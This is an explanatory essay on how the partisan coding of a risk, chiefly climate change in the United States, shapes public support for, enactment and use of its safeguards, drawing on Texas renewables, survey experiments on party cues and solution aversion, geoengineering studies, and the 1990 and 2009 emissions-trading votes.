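# How the ideological coding of a risk affects the adoption of its safeguards

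## What it means for a risk to be politically coded

A risk, or a measure against it, is ideologically coded when it comes to signal membership of one political or social group. Climate change in the United States is a textbook case, because a person's view on whether human activity is warming the planet is a fair guide to how they vote. Measures against such a risk can still spread where the doubting side governs. Texas has voted for the Republican candidate in every presidential election since 1980, and only about a fifth of Republicans nationally attribute warming mainly to human activity. Yet Texas generated 28% of all American wind power in 2025, according to Climate Central, a non-profit organisation that reports on the climate. In the same year it passed California, a Democratic state, in utility-scale solar power, with 58,634 gigawatt-hours against 53,713, according to Inside Climate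 News' *Texas Seizes the Solar Crown From California*. California still leads in small installations such as rooftop panels.

A safeguard is a technical or regulatory measure proposed to reduce a risk. Examples include wind turbines, solar farms, vaccines, limits on radiation doses, and tests of what an AI model can do. How far the coding of a risk carries over to the adoption of its safeguards is an open question, but the Texan figures rule out the simplest answer.

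### Coding and ordinary disagreement

People disagree about risks for many reasons unrelated to group membership. A coal miner and a nurse may disagree about a carbon tax because the miner stands to lose a job. A libertarian may accept every finding of climate science and still object to the tax on principle. Both disagreements would exist even if nobody knew what anyone else thought. Political coding adds another motive, the wish to stay in good standing with one's own side, which affects people's views only because others treat those views as a sign of which side they are on.

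Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who has done much of the research on this subject, writes that the change turns positions on facts into "badges of loyalty to opposing groups" (*What is the "science of science communication"?*, 2015). The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2013), an essay from Kahan's research group, explains the reasoning behind this idea. Nothing an ordinary person does as a voter or consumer materially affects the climate, so a mistaken belief about the climate does that person no harm. A belief that offends friends, colleagues or fellow churchgoers can do the person considerable harm. It therefore makes sense for the individual to give more weight to the group's views than to the evidence, though the public result may be bad for everybody. The argument is weaker when a mistake harms the person who makes it. Somebody who wrongly refuses a vaccine may catch the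 disease, and so has more reason to get the facts right.

Most risks never become politically coded. Kahan gives the examples of artificially sweetened drinks, medical x-rays and the magnetic fields around power lines, and estimates that there are orders of magnitude more such risks than risks that divide the public along cultural lines. People do not understand the science of these risks any better than the science of the divisive ones. Americans divide politically over radiation from nuclear plants but not over radiation from medical x-rays, so the physical hazard alone can hardly explain the division.

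In practice people have mixed motives, and an outsider cannot identify them from a single opinion. A split over a question of fact, such as whether the planet is warming, is better evidence of coding than a split over a tax, because a person's income and idea of liberty have no bearing on the factual answer. Even then, two groups may differ only because they trust different experts.

A risk, a safeguard against it and the people who promote the safeguard can each be politically coded, and their codes can differ. Climate change is chiefly a Democratic concern, for example, but nuclear power, which produces little carbon dioxide, draws more support from Republicans. Wind power in Texas began with Republican support. Governor Rick Perry backed a law in 2005 that led to transmission lines from the windy west of the state to its cities, according to Axios' *The politics of renewable energy in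 Texas* (2023). His Republican successor, Greg Abbott, called wind and solar unreliable after a deadly winter storm in 2021, although every kind of generation had faltered in it. In 2025 Texan legislators filed bills to require special permits for wind and solar projects and to reserve half of new capacity for "dispatchable" plants, a category that excluded both. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the bills, and neither became law. Over those twenty years climate change remained chiefly a Democratic concern, but wind power lost some of its standing among politicians in the party that first promoted it.

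### The partisan gap

The usual measure of a political divide is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between supporters of two parties on the same survey question. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a survey of 3,524 American adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, carried out in March 2026. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 75% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, compared with 21% of Republicans and people who lean Republican, a gap of 54 points. The gap differs on related questions in the same survey.

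| Survey answer, March 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is mostly due to human activity | 75% | 21% | 54 | 48% |
| The federal government does too little about climate change | 87% | 31% | 56 | 60% |
| Climate change is harming Americans a great deal or quite a bit | 68% | 22% | 46 | 46% |
| The US should take part in international climate efforts | 92% | 54% | 38 | 73% |

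The gap between the parties' support for a safeguard is not enough to predict whether a country will adopt it, because the gap doesn't show how high support is. A 40-point gap could mean 95% support in one party and 55% in the other (a majority in both), or 45% and 5% (a majority in neither). International climate efforts resemble the first case. Nearly all Democrats and most Republicans favour them, yet the Trump administration has withdrawn from international climate agreements.

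The partisan gap can also change little when policy reverses. Under President Biden, 80% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said that the federal government was doing too little about climate change, a gap of 51 points. By March 2026, the Trump administration had weakened limits on power plant emissions and standards for fuel efficiency, and the figures were 87% and 31%, a gap of 56 points. The Republican figure rose by only two points, although one would expect many more people to say that the government does too little when it does much less. The figures fit two explanations. Most Republicans may have been content with both levels of effort, or many may have answered to show which side they were on.

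A party average also hides differences within the party. Among Republicans under 30, 48% said the government does too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. The political coding of a risk may influence younger members of a party much less than older ones.

### Three levels of uptake and four routes to them

Uptake means the adoption of a safeguard, measured separately as public support, enactment in law, and actual use. Support comes from citizens, and pollsters can measure it in percentages. Legislators, regulators and judges control enactment, which can be partial and which a later government can undo. Use depends on the companies that build safeguards, the doctors who prescribe them and the households that buy them, and it is measured in physical units such as gigawatt-hours or doses. A safeguard can do well on one measure and poorly on another. International climate efforts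 have public support but have not been enacted. Texas uses a great deal of wind power, although few in its governing party accept the case for it as a climate measure. A law that no agency enforces would count as enacted but not used.

Coding might affect the uptake of safeguards in four ways. One is through party cues, which tell people which party or politician backs a proposal and which people may use in place of its content. Few voters have time to read an energy bill, and the sponsor's name is a quick and often reasonable guide for anyone who has usually agreed with that sponsor. Once a subject is strongly coded, the subject itself can act as a cue before any politician has spoken. The influence of cues varies greatly by context. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that information about the policy weakens this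 influence, whereas effortful thinking alone does not. If that holds widely, cues should affect opinions of obscure technical measures more than opinions of familiar ones, since most people know nothing about the obscure measures except who supports them.

Solution aversion is doubting that a problem is real or serious because one dislikes the remedy usually offered for it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed it as a partial explanation of Republican scepticism about environmental science, which people commonly associate with remedies that conflict with conservative values. They found a similar tendency among supporters of gun control when the subject was crime, so it is not specific to either side. As Troy Campbell put it in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening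 than the problem." This can happen without any party endorsing anything. An unpopular safeguard can therefore reduce support for other safeguards against the same risk, because people who stop believing in the problem have no reason to want any of them.

Both of these routes depend on what voters think, but parties' alliances with interest groups can bypass voters almost entirely. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes a party as a coalition of groups with intense, narrow demands that join forces to control which candidates are chosen, when few voters are watching. In its parable, shepherds want a tariff on imported wool, teachers want new schools, clergy want a ban on Sunday drinking and coffee growers want a highway. None of them can win much alone, so they agree to back one candidate who will give each of them something. The drinking ban then angers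 the saloon keepers, who draw the teachers and coffee growers into a rival party. After several elections, people see the two sets of policies as natural worldviews, one "conservative" and one "liberal". The voters who follow politics most closely are the surest that public works, secularism and free trade belong together, even though supporting a highway doesn't imply any position on a wool tariff.

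A coalition may add a safeguard to such a bundle because one of its industries would profit from it, or oppose the safeguard because one of its industries would lose. Legislators may then block a measure that most of the public supports, and the public may learn the measure's political coding afterwards from how its politicians behave. In that sequence, the coding results from the blocking and does not explain it. Bawn and colleagues concede that decisive tests of their theory are hard to find, and claim only to have shown that it is plausible.

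Finally, relabelling means keeping much of a safeguard's content while changing its name or stated purpose. Columbia Business School credits Texas with presenting renewable energy as an economic opportunity instead of an environmental mandate. Kahan gives a more deliberate example from southeast Florida, where residents are as divided over the cause of warming as other Americans are. Four counties there adopted a joint plan with more than 100 climate measures after officials asked what the region needed in practice and never raised the question of cause. A new label may win over some voters, but it probably helps politicians more, because they can enact a measure under one name after denouncing it under another. Opponents can also use relabelling. Canary Media, a news site that covers clean energy, described a shift in American energy vocabulary in 2025 towards "dominance", in which worries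 about household bills and grid reliability became arguments for coal.

### Cultural cognition

The best-known general theory of why risks become politically coded is cultural cognition, which holds that people judge risks in ways that fit the values of their groups. It developed from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They classified ways of life by "group", the degree to which people depend on one another or fend for themselves, and "grid", the degree to which rank, sex or age fixes a person's role. They argued that each way of life has its own list of dangers, because blaming a disaster on an activity helps restrain the people who engage in it. Individualists, who value commerce, should therefore play down environmental risks. So should people attached to hierarchy, who take warnings about these risks as accusations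 against those in charge. Egalitarians with a strong sense of community should readily believe the warnings, since they already suspect industry of causing injustice. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, put the theory into a form that surveys could test. Earlier researchers had used a separate questionnaire scale for each worldview, so one person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Kahan and colleagues gave each respondent a single position on two continuous scales, from hierarchy to egalitarianism and from individualism to communitarianism. They also added psychological mechanisms, chiefly the tendency to credit evidence and experts that agree with one's own group. Unlike the common view that people dispute risks out of ignorance, the theory predicts that those best at handling scientific evidence will be the most divided,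 and surveys on climate change support this. The theory's explanation is that these people are also best at defending their side.

Cultural cognition and the coalition theory of parties differ on whether values or political bargains come first. Douglas and Wildavsky argue that values determine which risks people attend to, while Bawn and colleagues argue that interest groups strike a bargain and a worldview then grows up around it. If values come first, a given risk should divide people in much the same way wherever similar values exist, and presenting it differently will achieve little unless that changes what the remedy implies for commerce or authority. If bargains come first, the same safeguard could be associated with the left in one country and the right in another, and could switch sides when an industry changes its allies. Kahan's later work is compatible with both accounts, since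 he allows that some conflicts arise by chance and that interested parties stir up others.

### Coding, cost and profit

The effect of political coding is hard to measure, mainly because coded safeguards often also differ in what they cost and who profits. The economic label could explain Texas's wind and solar farms, but so could the state's strong wind, sunshine and open land, and the permitting and grid connection procedures that Columbia Business School says let solar projects start up unusually fast. A developer who expects a good return can build there regardless of their views on climate. Opponents have material interests too. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that Axios describes as bankrolled by oilmen, has campaigned hard against renewable energy. More generally, the Federation of American Scientists' *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda* traces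 the passage and survival of climate policies to how they distribute benefits and costs among constituencies.

Comparing safeguards of equal cost does not fully isolate the effect of political coding, because coding can itself change costs. Had the Texas permit bill passed, wind farms in the state would have become slower and more expensive to build, and an analyst who later adjusted for expense would have removed part of the political effect. A safeguard's merits also complicate the comparison. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, so a legislator of any party who worries about the grid on a still winter night may be reasoning about engineering. Survey researchers can hold a proposal constant and change only its sponsor, but this measures support, not whether the proposal is enacted or used. The most informative cases for enactment and use are those in which the coding changed while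 costs stayed roughly the same, or in which two measures with similar costs and beneficiaries were coded differently.

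## Experiments that change only the sponsor or the remedy

In survey experiments on political coding, researchers randomly assign participants to read versions of a text that differ in one detail. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, that detail is responsible. Changing the sponsor measures the effect of party cues, and changing the remedy measures solution aversion. The effect of a remedy's political meaning is harder to isolate, because a carbon tax and a new technology also differ in cost. But neither cost nor political meaning has much bearing on whether a scientific forecast is sound, so a reader's opinion of the forecast should stay the same whichever remedy comes with it.

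### The same carbon price from either party

Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, has explained why he dismissed climate change in the 1990s without looking into the science: "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it." Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, tested how common that reaction is. They based their design on a 2003 experiment in which the psychologist Cohen showed students either a generous or a stringent welfare policy and told them that 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives backed it, compared with 10% of the other's. Cohen's liberal students favoured whatever Democrats supposedly backed, even the stringent policy, and his conservative students did the same with Republicans.

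The 2014 version used a national panel of 1,056 Americans and two ways of making polluters pay for carbon dioxide. Some people read about emissions trading, also called cap-and-trade, in which the government caps total emissions and divides the cap into permits that polluters can buy and sell. Others read about a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which the government offsets by cutting other taxes. Within each group, some learned that House Democrats had proposed the policy and House Republicans opposed it, and the rest learned the reverse. Everyone then rated their own support on a scale from −3 to +3.

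In a reply to a commentary on their paper, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) counted everyone above the midpoint of the scale as a supporter and everyone below it as an opponent. The last column below shows the rest, who were at the midpoint.

| Who answered, and whose proposal it was | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, Republican proposal | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Republicans, Democratic proposal | 49% | 39% | 12% |
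| Democrats, Democratic proposal | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| Democrats, Republican proposal | 68% | 16% | 16% |

Of every 39 Republicans who opposed the policy when Democrats proposed it, about 21 would presumably have opposed it from their own side too. The other 18 or so objected because of the sponsor. This assumes that hardly anyone prefers a policy because the other party proposed it. The share of Republicans with no view barely changed, so the sponsor did more than sway a few undecided people. Van Boven and colleagues point out that opposition halved in both parties when the respondent's own side made the proposal. The drop was 18 percentage points among Republicans but only 9 among Democrats, few of whom opposed carbon pricing in the first place.

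The sponsor had much less effect on the policy's overall popularity. In an electorate split equally between Democrats and Republicans, these figures would give a Democratic proposal 66% support and 23% opposition, and a Republican one 68% support and about 19% opposition. Yet the partisan gap in support would be 34 points for the Democratic proposal and zero for the Republican one. A party cue of this kind changes who supports a policy far more than how many people support it. That matters a great deal if a bill needs votes from both parties, but rather little if a simple majority of the public decides.

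The policy itself also made some difference, with people rating the carbon tax an average of 0.33 points higher than emissions trading. Changing the sponsor had about twice that effect, changing Democrats' ratings by 0.60 points and Republicans' by 0.74. Democrats and Republicans preferred the tax to emissions trading by similar amounts, even though conservative economists and politicians had promoted it as a way to price carbon without enlarging the government. The sponsor mattered about equally for both policies.

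Belief in climate change predicted support better than the sponsor did. Belief accounted for roughly 35% of the variation, while the match between a person's party and the sponsor's accounted for about 4% of what was left. This comparison somewhat favors belief, because the researchers assigned the sponsor at random but could only measure belief. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that some people may doubt climate change because they dislike carbon pricing, in which case part of the 35% is solution aversion. Still, the experiment does not show that people ignore what they think about the problem and simply follow their party.

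The experiment also didn't test the policy without a sponsor, and each version paired one party's support with the other's opposition. We therefore can't determine from the results whether Republicans became more supportive of a proposal because Republicans backed it or because Democrats opposed it. If most of the effect comes from endorsement by one's own party, trying to remove a safeguard's ideological coding by keeping politicians' names off it would gain little support.

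Van Boven and colleagues suggest that people follow their party partly because they think everyone else does. Respondents estimated the average Republican's support for a Democratic proposal at −0.82, when it was −0.07, close to neutral. They estimated the average Democrat's support for a Republican proposal at −0.05, when it was 0.85. Respondents' estimates of what fellow party members thought statistically accounted for much of the sponsor's effect on their own views. If this explanation is right, accurate information about what other Republicans and Democrats think could weaken the sponsor's effect. However, people also tend to assume that others agree with them, so the same correlation would appear if their own views shaped their estimates. A stronger test would give randomly chosen respondents the true figures and see whether the sponsor then mattered less.

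### The same warning with a different remedy

Campbell and Kay examined solution aversion in four studies on climate change, air pollution and crime. In the best-known experiment, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then considered a policy to address the warming. Some saw a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others saw a policy that relied on the free market and green technology. According to Duke University's own account, *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (Duke Today, 2014), 22% of the Republicans who saw regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who saw the market remedy. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

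Newspapers have printed other figures. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that 17% or 64% of Republicans, depending on the remedy they saw, and about 80% of Democrats, whichever remedy they saw, agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The two sets of figures probably come from different questions, one about the size of the temperature rise and the other about agreement with the panel. Both show a large effect among Republicans.

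The Democrats' steadiness is weak evidence that they reason any better, since neither remedy was one that Democrats particularly dislike. Campbell and Kay's study of crime did test such a remedy. People read about violent home break-ins together with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. When the proposal was for looser laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

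Both results could instead reflect distrust of the messenger. Someone who sees a forecast of warming beside a proposal for a new tax may suspect that the forecaster wants the tax and has exaggerated to get it. Such distrust can be reasonable when the messenger has a stake in the outcome. The experiments can't easily distinguish it from a wish that an unwelcome remedy were unnecessary. The two would call for different responses, because distrust might fade if someone with no interest in the remedy made the same forecast, whereas dislike of the remedy would not.

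The small samples are a bigger worry. Each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants. With participants divided between two parties and two remedies, roughly 30 to 45 Republicans read each version of the climate text. In groups that small, a measured difference of 33 points is compatible with a true difference of about 10 to 55 points. Effects found in small studies also tend to be overestimated, because a modest true effect reaches statistical significance only if chance inflates it. Duke's account itself notes that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

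### Geoengineering as the remedy

A larger experiment used geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the Earth's environment to offset warming. Proposals include machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and sprays that reflect sunlight away from the planet. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2015, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues reasoned that people who prize commerce and technology would find this remedy flattering. A limit on emissions implies that industry is to blame, while geoengineering relies on engineers to fix the problem.

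About 1,500 Americans and 1,500 English people took part. Each person first read one of three newspaper stories. In one, a scientific society called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, the same society called for investment in geoengineering. The third, a control, was about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights. All participants then read an article from an invented journal and judged how sound it was. The article warned that carbon dioxide would remain in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, so that even an immediate end to emissions would leave the world at risk for over 1,000 years.

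The story about geoengineering divided the two sides less than the story about emission limits did. Hierarchical individualists, whom cultural cognition theory expects to play down environmental risks, rated the article 0.17 higher on a standardised scale, while their opposites, the egalitarian communitarians, rated it 0.20 lower. As with the carbon-pricing sponsors, the change in political meaning moved the two groups in opposite directions and left average acceptance of the evidence about the same.

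The two sides were also no closer after the geoengineering story than after the one about traffic lights. Among Americans, the story about emission limits pushed them further apart, and the geoengineering story did not. Kahan and colleagues answer that real life has no control condition, because people usually hear about climate science during an argument over what to do. That is a fair defence, but it makes the finding modest. The gap between the two groups on how dangerous climate change is, as opposed to how good the article was, did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

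Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, raised a more basic objection on Skeptical Science, a website that answers common doubts about climate research. The study's published abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to emission cuts, but the newspaper story that participants read called emission limits "a wasteful and futile strategy" and said geoengineering would spare consumers and businesses the cost of those limits. The story expressed no doubt that the technology would work. Skuce cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that removing carbon dioxide directly from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 a tonne, well above the usual cost of avoiding emissions. Reflecting sunlight is cheap, but doing it safely would require international regulation, which is unlikely to please people who distrust distant authorities. In a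 Brookings Institution poll, people who deny that the planet is warming overwhelmingly expected adding materials to the atmosphere to do more harm than good.

An idealised remedy is a legitimate way to test whether a remedy can affect how people judge evidence, and Skuce accepts that the study shows a small effect of that kind. But the study gives no guidance to a scientist who has to describe geoengineering truthfully, with its costs and dangers.

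A later study did use a truthful description, but to test a different question. Some critics fear that news of geoengineering will make people feel safe and so weaken their support for cutting emissions. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024. They preregistered the study, filing their analysis plan before collecting the data, which limits the scope for picking flattering results afterwards. Some participants read a short account of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, including its risks. Others read about the need to cut emissions, about both subjects, or about neither. All participants then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax, more nuclear power and stricter fuel efficiency standards.

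None of the texts significantly changed average support for the policies. People who had shown little concern about warming became slightly more favourable after reading about geoengineering, by about 0.12 standard deviations, but the difference between them and everyone else was not quite statistically significant. Reading about geoengineering also made people less confident that technology could solve the problem without emission cuts. In an earlier experiment that Antoan and colleagues discuss, a highly optimistic description of the same technology reduced support for emission cuts, but a more moderate one did not. This supports Skuce's complaint that the wording matters. An attractive remedy can change people's views when the description leaves out its drawbacks, but the change seems to shrink or disappear when the description includes them.

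### How strong the effects are

The evidence for party cues is stronger than the evidence for solution aversion. The carbon-pricing experiment had several hundred people from each party, and its result is consistent with many earlier studies. A later experiment on geoengineering found a similar effect. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) measured 2,000 American voters' responses to messages that varied in source and argument. The messages presented geoengineering as a complement to emission cuts, a substitute for them, or a temptation to neglect them. Whether the source belonged to the voter's own party strongly influenced support, and it mattered more than the argument.

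Solution aversion looks smaller in larger samples. If opinions follow a bell curve, the rise from 22% to 55% among Campbell and Kay's Republicans equals about 0.9 standard deviations. The corresponding shift among Kahan's hierarchical individualists was 0.17 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different remedies and asked different questions, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain by wording alone. The lower figure comes from a sample many times larger and is probably the better guide to how the public responds to a new remedy for a familiar problem.

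Other attempts to fit climate messages to conservative values have a mixed record. Psychologists reported in 2016 that conservatives responded better to messages about restoring the environment of the past than to messages about protecting its future, but later researchers failed to reproduce some of those results. Having fellow conservatives deliver the message has also produced inconsistent findings, even though party sponsors have a strong effect. The reason may be that people learn what their side has decided from a House party's endorsement, while a single sympathetic conservative shows only that one member disagrees.

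Coding can give two groups different starting beliefs while leaving both open to argument. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide in 60 countries* describes a test of 11 kinds of climate message on 51,224 people. Liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the messages affected the two groups' beliefs differently. If such messages commonly persuaded liberals but made conservatives believe less, a sample of that size should have revealed it. The result is consistent with Tappin and Mckay's earlier finding that information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues.

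American results may not hold elsewhere. In the same study, the difference in belief between liberals and conservatives across the 60 countries was 0.29 standard deviations. In Van Boven's American panel of 2014, the difference between Democrats and Republicans works out to about 0.8. The comparison is rough, because the international researchers divided each country's respondents at the middle of its political scale, which puts many moderates in both groups. In Kahan's experiment, which used the same conditions in both countries, English participants were less divided than American ones whichever newspaper story they had read.

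Most of this research concerns mitigation (reducing emissions), and much less concerns adaptation, such as building sea walls or preparing for drought. Ideological coding could easily affect the two differently, because a town that pays for a sea wall gets the protection itself, and its residents don't have to blame an industry or agree on why the sea is rising. An experiment on a carbon tax may therefore overstate how much coding affects climate safeguards in general.

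### From survey answers to uptake

Nearly all the outcomes in these experiments are opinions about hypothetical proposals. Dent, Benedict and colleagues (2021) combined 76 American experiments on climate messages and compared their effects on attitudes. Van Boven's team also asked whether people would e-mail their representative in Congress to support the carbon-pricing policy. Among Democrats, 43% said they would when their own party proposed it and 30% when the other party did; among Republicans, the figures were 30% and 22%. Fewer than half of the Republicans who supported a Republican proposal said they would write, and the researchers concede that saying yes to such a question is different from writing unprompted. Researchers have recently begun to study more than attitudes. Fabre, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political,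 and financial climate advocacy*, tested 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to advocate for climate action in public, through politics or with money.

Survey answers could overstate the influence of coding, because they have no consequences and a respondent can use one to show support for a party without holding the opinion very firmly. They could also understate it, because they are private. If people adopt their group's position to avoid trouble with friends and colleagues, an anonymous questionnaire removes much of the pressure they would feel at a town meeting or during a vote in Congress. Inglis described speaking about climate change to a gathering of House Republicans in Utah, where nobody asked a question. In his account, they feared that a loud colleague would attack anyone who showed interest, although people told him in private that something had to be done.

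The use of some safeguards hardly depends on what the public thinks of their sponsor. Once a carbon tax is law, a power company pays it whichever party wrote it, and the company's engineers will compare the cost of the tax with the cost of cleaner equipment. The public support measured in an experiment on a carbon tax might therefore influence whether the tax is enacted, but enactment would then largely determine its use. Vaccines are different because each person or parent decides separately whether to accept a dose, so a hostile party cue could reduce use long after the law had approved the vaccine.

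Enactment also depends on a much smaller group than the one researchers survey. The carbon-pricing experiment told respondents that a whole party in the House backed the proposal, a cue that no single politician can supply. Inglis proposed a revenue-neutral carbon tax, publicly accepted climate science and lost the 2010 Republican primary in his district heavily. Asked about the survey results, he told Van Boven and colleagues that the people who mattered were "the 18% who cared enough to show up". In the experiment, 68% of Republicans supported carbon pricing when their own party proposed it, and 21% opposed it. If those opponents are the people most likely to vote in a primary, they could make up an entire electorate of that size.

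## Emissions trading: acid rain in 1990 and carbon in 2009

In 1990 most members of both parties in Congress voted for a law that used emissions trading to reduce acid rain. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that used emissions trading for carbon dioxide, but only eight Republicans voted for it, and the Senate never voted on it. Between those years, environmental protection had become one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. The two cases are about as close as real legislation comes to a test of one safeguard before and after its field became ideologically coded. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because cutting carbon costs far more than cutting sulphur.

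### How a permit market works

Suppose two power plants each emit 10,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 20,000 tons to 14,000. The newer plant can cut its emissions for $200 a ton, and the older one for $800. If the government orders each plant to cut 3,000 tons, the newer one spends $600,000 and the older one $2.4 million, for a total of $3 million.

Under emissions trading, the government instead gives each plant permits for 7,000 tons and lets them trade. The newer plant cuts 6,000 tons for $1.2 million and sells its 3,000 spare permits to the older plant for, say, $500 each. The older plant pays $1.5 million for the permits and cuts nothing, which saves it $900,000 compared with obeying the order. The newer plant makes a net $300,000, whereas obeying the order would have cost it $600,000. Emissions total 14,000 tons either way, but the total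 cost of the cuts falls from $3 million to $1.2 million.

The saving doesn't depend on who gets the permits initially. If the government gave all 14,000 to the older plant, the newer one would still do all the cutting and buy the 4,000 permits it needed, and only the division of the money would change. Legislators can therefore use free permits to win over opponents without raising emissions or, if trading is easy, the total cost. A government that sells the permits gives up that advantage but collects revenue, and to the companies' customers the result looks much like a tax.

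### Sulphur dioxide under George H. W. Bush

By the late 1980s many Americans worried that acid rain was damaging forests and lakes. It came mainly from sulphur dioxide, which coal-fired power plants emit. Earlier regulation had made the problem worse, because power companies met local air standards in the 1970s by building more than 400 tall chimneys. These spared nearby towns but spread the gas tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

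Insofar as emissions trading was politically coded in 1990, it was coded as conservative. Nearly all pollution rules at the time either set one emission limit for a whole class of plants or required companies to install particular equipment. President Bush proposed a permit market instead. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) recount in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that Ronald Reagan's administration had already used trading to phase lead out of petrol, which saved about $250 million a year compared with a conventional rule. Liberals and environmentalists strongly condemned such markets, and some people objected to any trade in "rights to pollute".

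The trading programme was part of a larger set of amendments to the Clean Air Act, and Congress voted on the whole package. The table shows those votes alongside the House vote of 2009.

| Vote | Result | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 1990 (acid rain and other air pollution) | 89–11 | 87% | 91% | 4 |
| House, 1990 (the same law) | 401–21 | 87% | 96% | 9 |
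| House, 2009 (carbon dioxide) | 219–212 | 4% | 83% | 79 |

Legislators in 1990 disagreed mostly by region. Their positions depended on how urban their area was and which fuels it relied on, so each party had supporters and opponents. Free permits softened the opposition. At the time, regulators set electricity prices according to companies' costs, so legislators assumed that the value of the permits would go to customers rather than shareholders.

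The programme began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units and expanded in 2000 to about 3,200. The national cap was 8.95 million tons a year, half the level of 1980. Companies had to pay $2,000 for each ton they emitted beyond their permits, and almost none exceeded them. Between 1990 and 2004 power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36%, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Estimates of how much less the programme cost than conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%.

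Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the deregulation of the railways rather than to trading, because deregulation had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. The benefits were different from those Congress had in mind. Forests and lakes recovered slowly, and more than 95% of the estimated benefit, worth $59 billion to $116 billion a year, came from people breathing fewer fine particles. In 1990 some economists had expected the benefits roughly to equal the costs. Nobody yet knew how far the benefits would exceed the costs, so an unusually obvious bargain does not explain that year's big majorities.

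Republican presidents took the lead on protecting the ozone layer as well as on acid rain. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Reagan called it a "monumental achievement", and the Senate ratified it unanimously in 1988. Belief in small government therefore does not seem to have ruled out support for environmental regulation, even by international treaty.

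The sulphur market collapsed for reasons that had little to do with party. After a bill to tighten the cap died in committee, George W. Bush's administration tried to do so by regulation in 2005. North Carolina, other states and several power companies sued, and in 2008 a federal court ruled that the Clean Air Act did not permit unlimited trading between states. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration appealed. The rules that followed allowed little trading between states, and the price of a permit fell from more than $1,200 in 2005 to 56 cents in 2012. Emissions stayed low because the new rules required cuts in each state.

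### From Republican backing to Waxman-Markey

The first President Bush's administration also urged other countries to use emissions trading for carbon dioxide. The European Union resisted the idea, then adopted it in 2003 and built by far the largest such market in the world at the time. In the United States, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger of California and Senator John McCain, both Republicans, proposed their own trading schemes. In 2007 McCain, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, the three leading presidential candidates, all supported a national carbon market. A bill to create one reached the Senate floor in June 2008. Senators voted 48 to 36 to proceed, short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by prolonging debate.

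The next attempt was the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its Democratic sponsors. It would have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 17% by 2020, mainly through emissions trading. The House passed it in June 2009 by seven votes. In July 2010, with the country still suffering from a deep recession, the Senate gave up on a companion bill.

Conservative Republicans and some Democrats from coal states attacked the bill as "cap-and-tax". Schmalensee and Stavins regard this as conservatives demonising their own invention. The label had some basis. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the government would give away 83% of the permits in 2020 but sell roughly 70% by 2035. In his 2009 budget message, President Obama had counted on selling all of them. A conservative who had approved of free permits for sulphur could consistently object to a scheme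 that would eventually raise a lot of revenue. But that objection does not explain why Republicans rejected the bill almost unanimously when most of the permits would be free for years.

The instrument's name also did not become especially unpopular with Republican voters. In the 2014 carbon-pricing experiment, they preferred a tax to emissions trading about as mildly as Democrats did. The risk itself had become ideologically coded, and the instrument seems to have lost support by association with it.

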